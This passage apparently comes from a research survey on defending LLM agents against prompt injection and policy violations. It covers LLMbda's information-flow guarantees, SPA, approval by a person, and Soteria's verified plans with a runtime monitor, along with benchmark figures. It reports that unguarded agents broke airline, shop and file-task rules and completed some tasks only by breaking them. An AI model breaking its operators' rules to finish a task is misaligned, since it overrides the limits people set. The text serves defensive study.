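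LLMbda is a small programming language for agents in which such leaks can't happen. Its main theorem is roughly that if two runs differ only in their secret inputs, every public result is equally likely in both, although a secret may still affect whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code the model writes during the run. Garby and colleagues proved it in Lean for the same interpreter that calls the model. A program can still mark a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted, but only with an explicit command that a reviewer can find.

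An agent written in LLMbda resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks switched off. Switching those checks on halves CaMeL's score. Whether the theorem rules out a given attack depends on the labels the programmer assigned and on which untrusted data the program treats as trusted.

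The same kind of protection has reduced task completion more in other systems. *SPA* (2026) reports that information-flow checks cut the share of AgentDojo tasks its agent completed from 53% to 29%, while removing four successful attacks out of 949. The checks stopped about half of all runs, usually because the agent tried to pass untrusted data to a more sensitive tool, which many legitimate tasks require.

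A person can decide such cases instead. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the program asks for human approval only when a call fails the information-flow check. This reduced approval requests by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 compared with a basic agent without these checks, with no loss in completed tasks. The guarantee for the approved calls depends on the person's judgement.

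### A permitted answer may still be wrong

A monitor that can only refuse individual calls can't enforce duties, such as reading a file back after writing it. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the model first write a plan in a small formal language. Dafny, an automatic program verifier, checks that the plan follows the rules, including such duties, on every branch and can't get stuck. One airline rule, for example, requires the agent to confirm, before cancelling a reservation, that none of its flights has been flown. If Dafny finds a violation, the model revises the plan. A monitor still checks every call during the run, since the model may depart from its plan. When the monitor blocks a call, the plan shows the model what it could do instead.

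He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks: 50 from an airline, 114 from a shop, and 43 that involve files, documents and a command line. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by the weakest and strongest of the four models on the airline tasks without a guard:

| Model and tasks | No guard | No guard, no rule broken | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 48.0 | 34.0 | 60.0 |
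| GPT-5.4-mini, shop | 27.2 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, files | 11.6 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 64.0 | 52.0 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, shop | 53.5 | 46.5 | 90.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, files | 30.2 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

He and colleagues conclude that safety need not reduce usefulness. The airline and shop results support this conclusion, although the planning makes each of these tasks about two to four times as expensive. The file results do not support it, because Opus completed 30.2% of those tasks without a guard and only 18.6% with Soteria. Some of the tasks it had completed by breaking a rule therefore remained undone with Soteria.

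The guarantee depends on the monitor. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, verified plans without the monitor still led to 12 violations. A guardrail that used a second language model as judge allowed 23 violations, compared with 29 with no guard.

With the monitor, no run broke a rule, because the monitor blocks any call that would violate a formula expressing one of the rules. A language model drafted these formulas and people checked them against the written policies, which took a few hours per benchmark. The researchers still had to correct some formulas and add missing ones when they audited the results. Even a complete set of rules would not ensure that the agent completes its tasks. GPT-5.4-mini followed every rule in all 114 shop tasks but completed only 40 of them.
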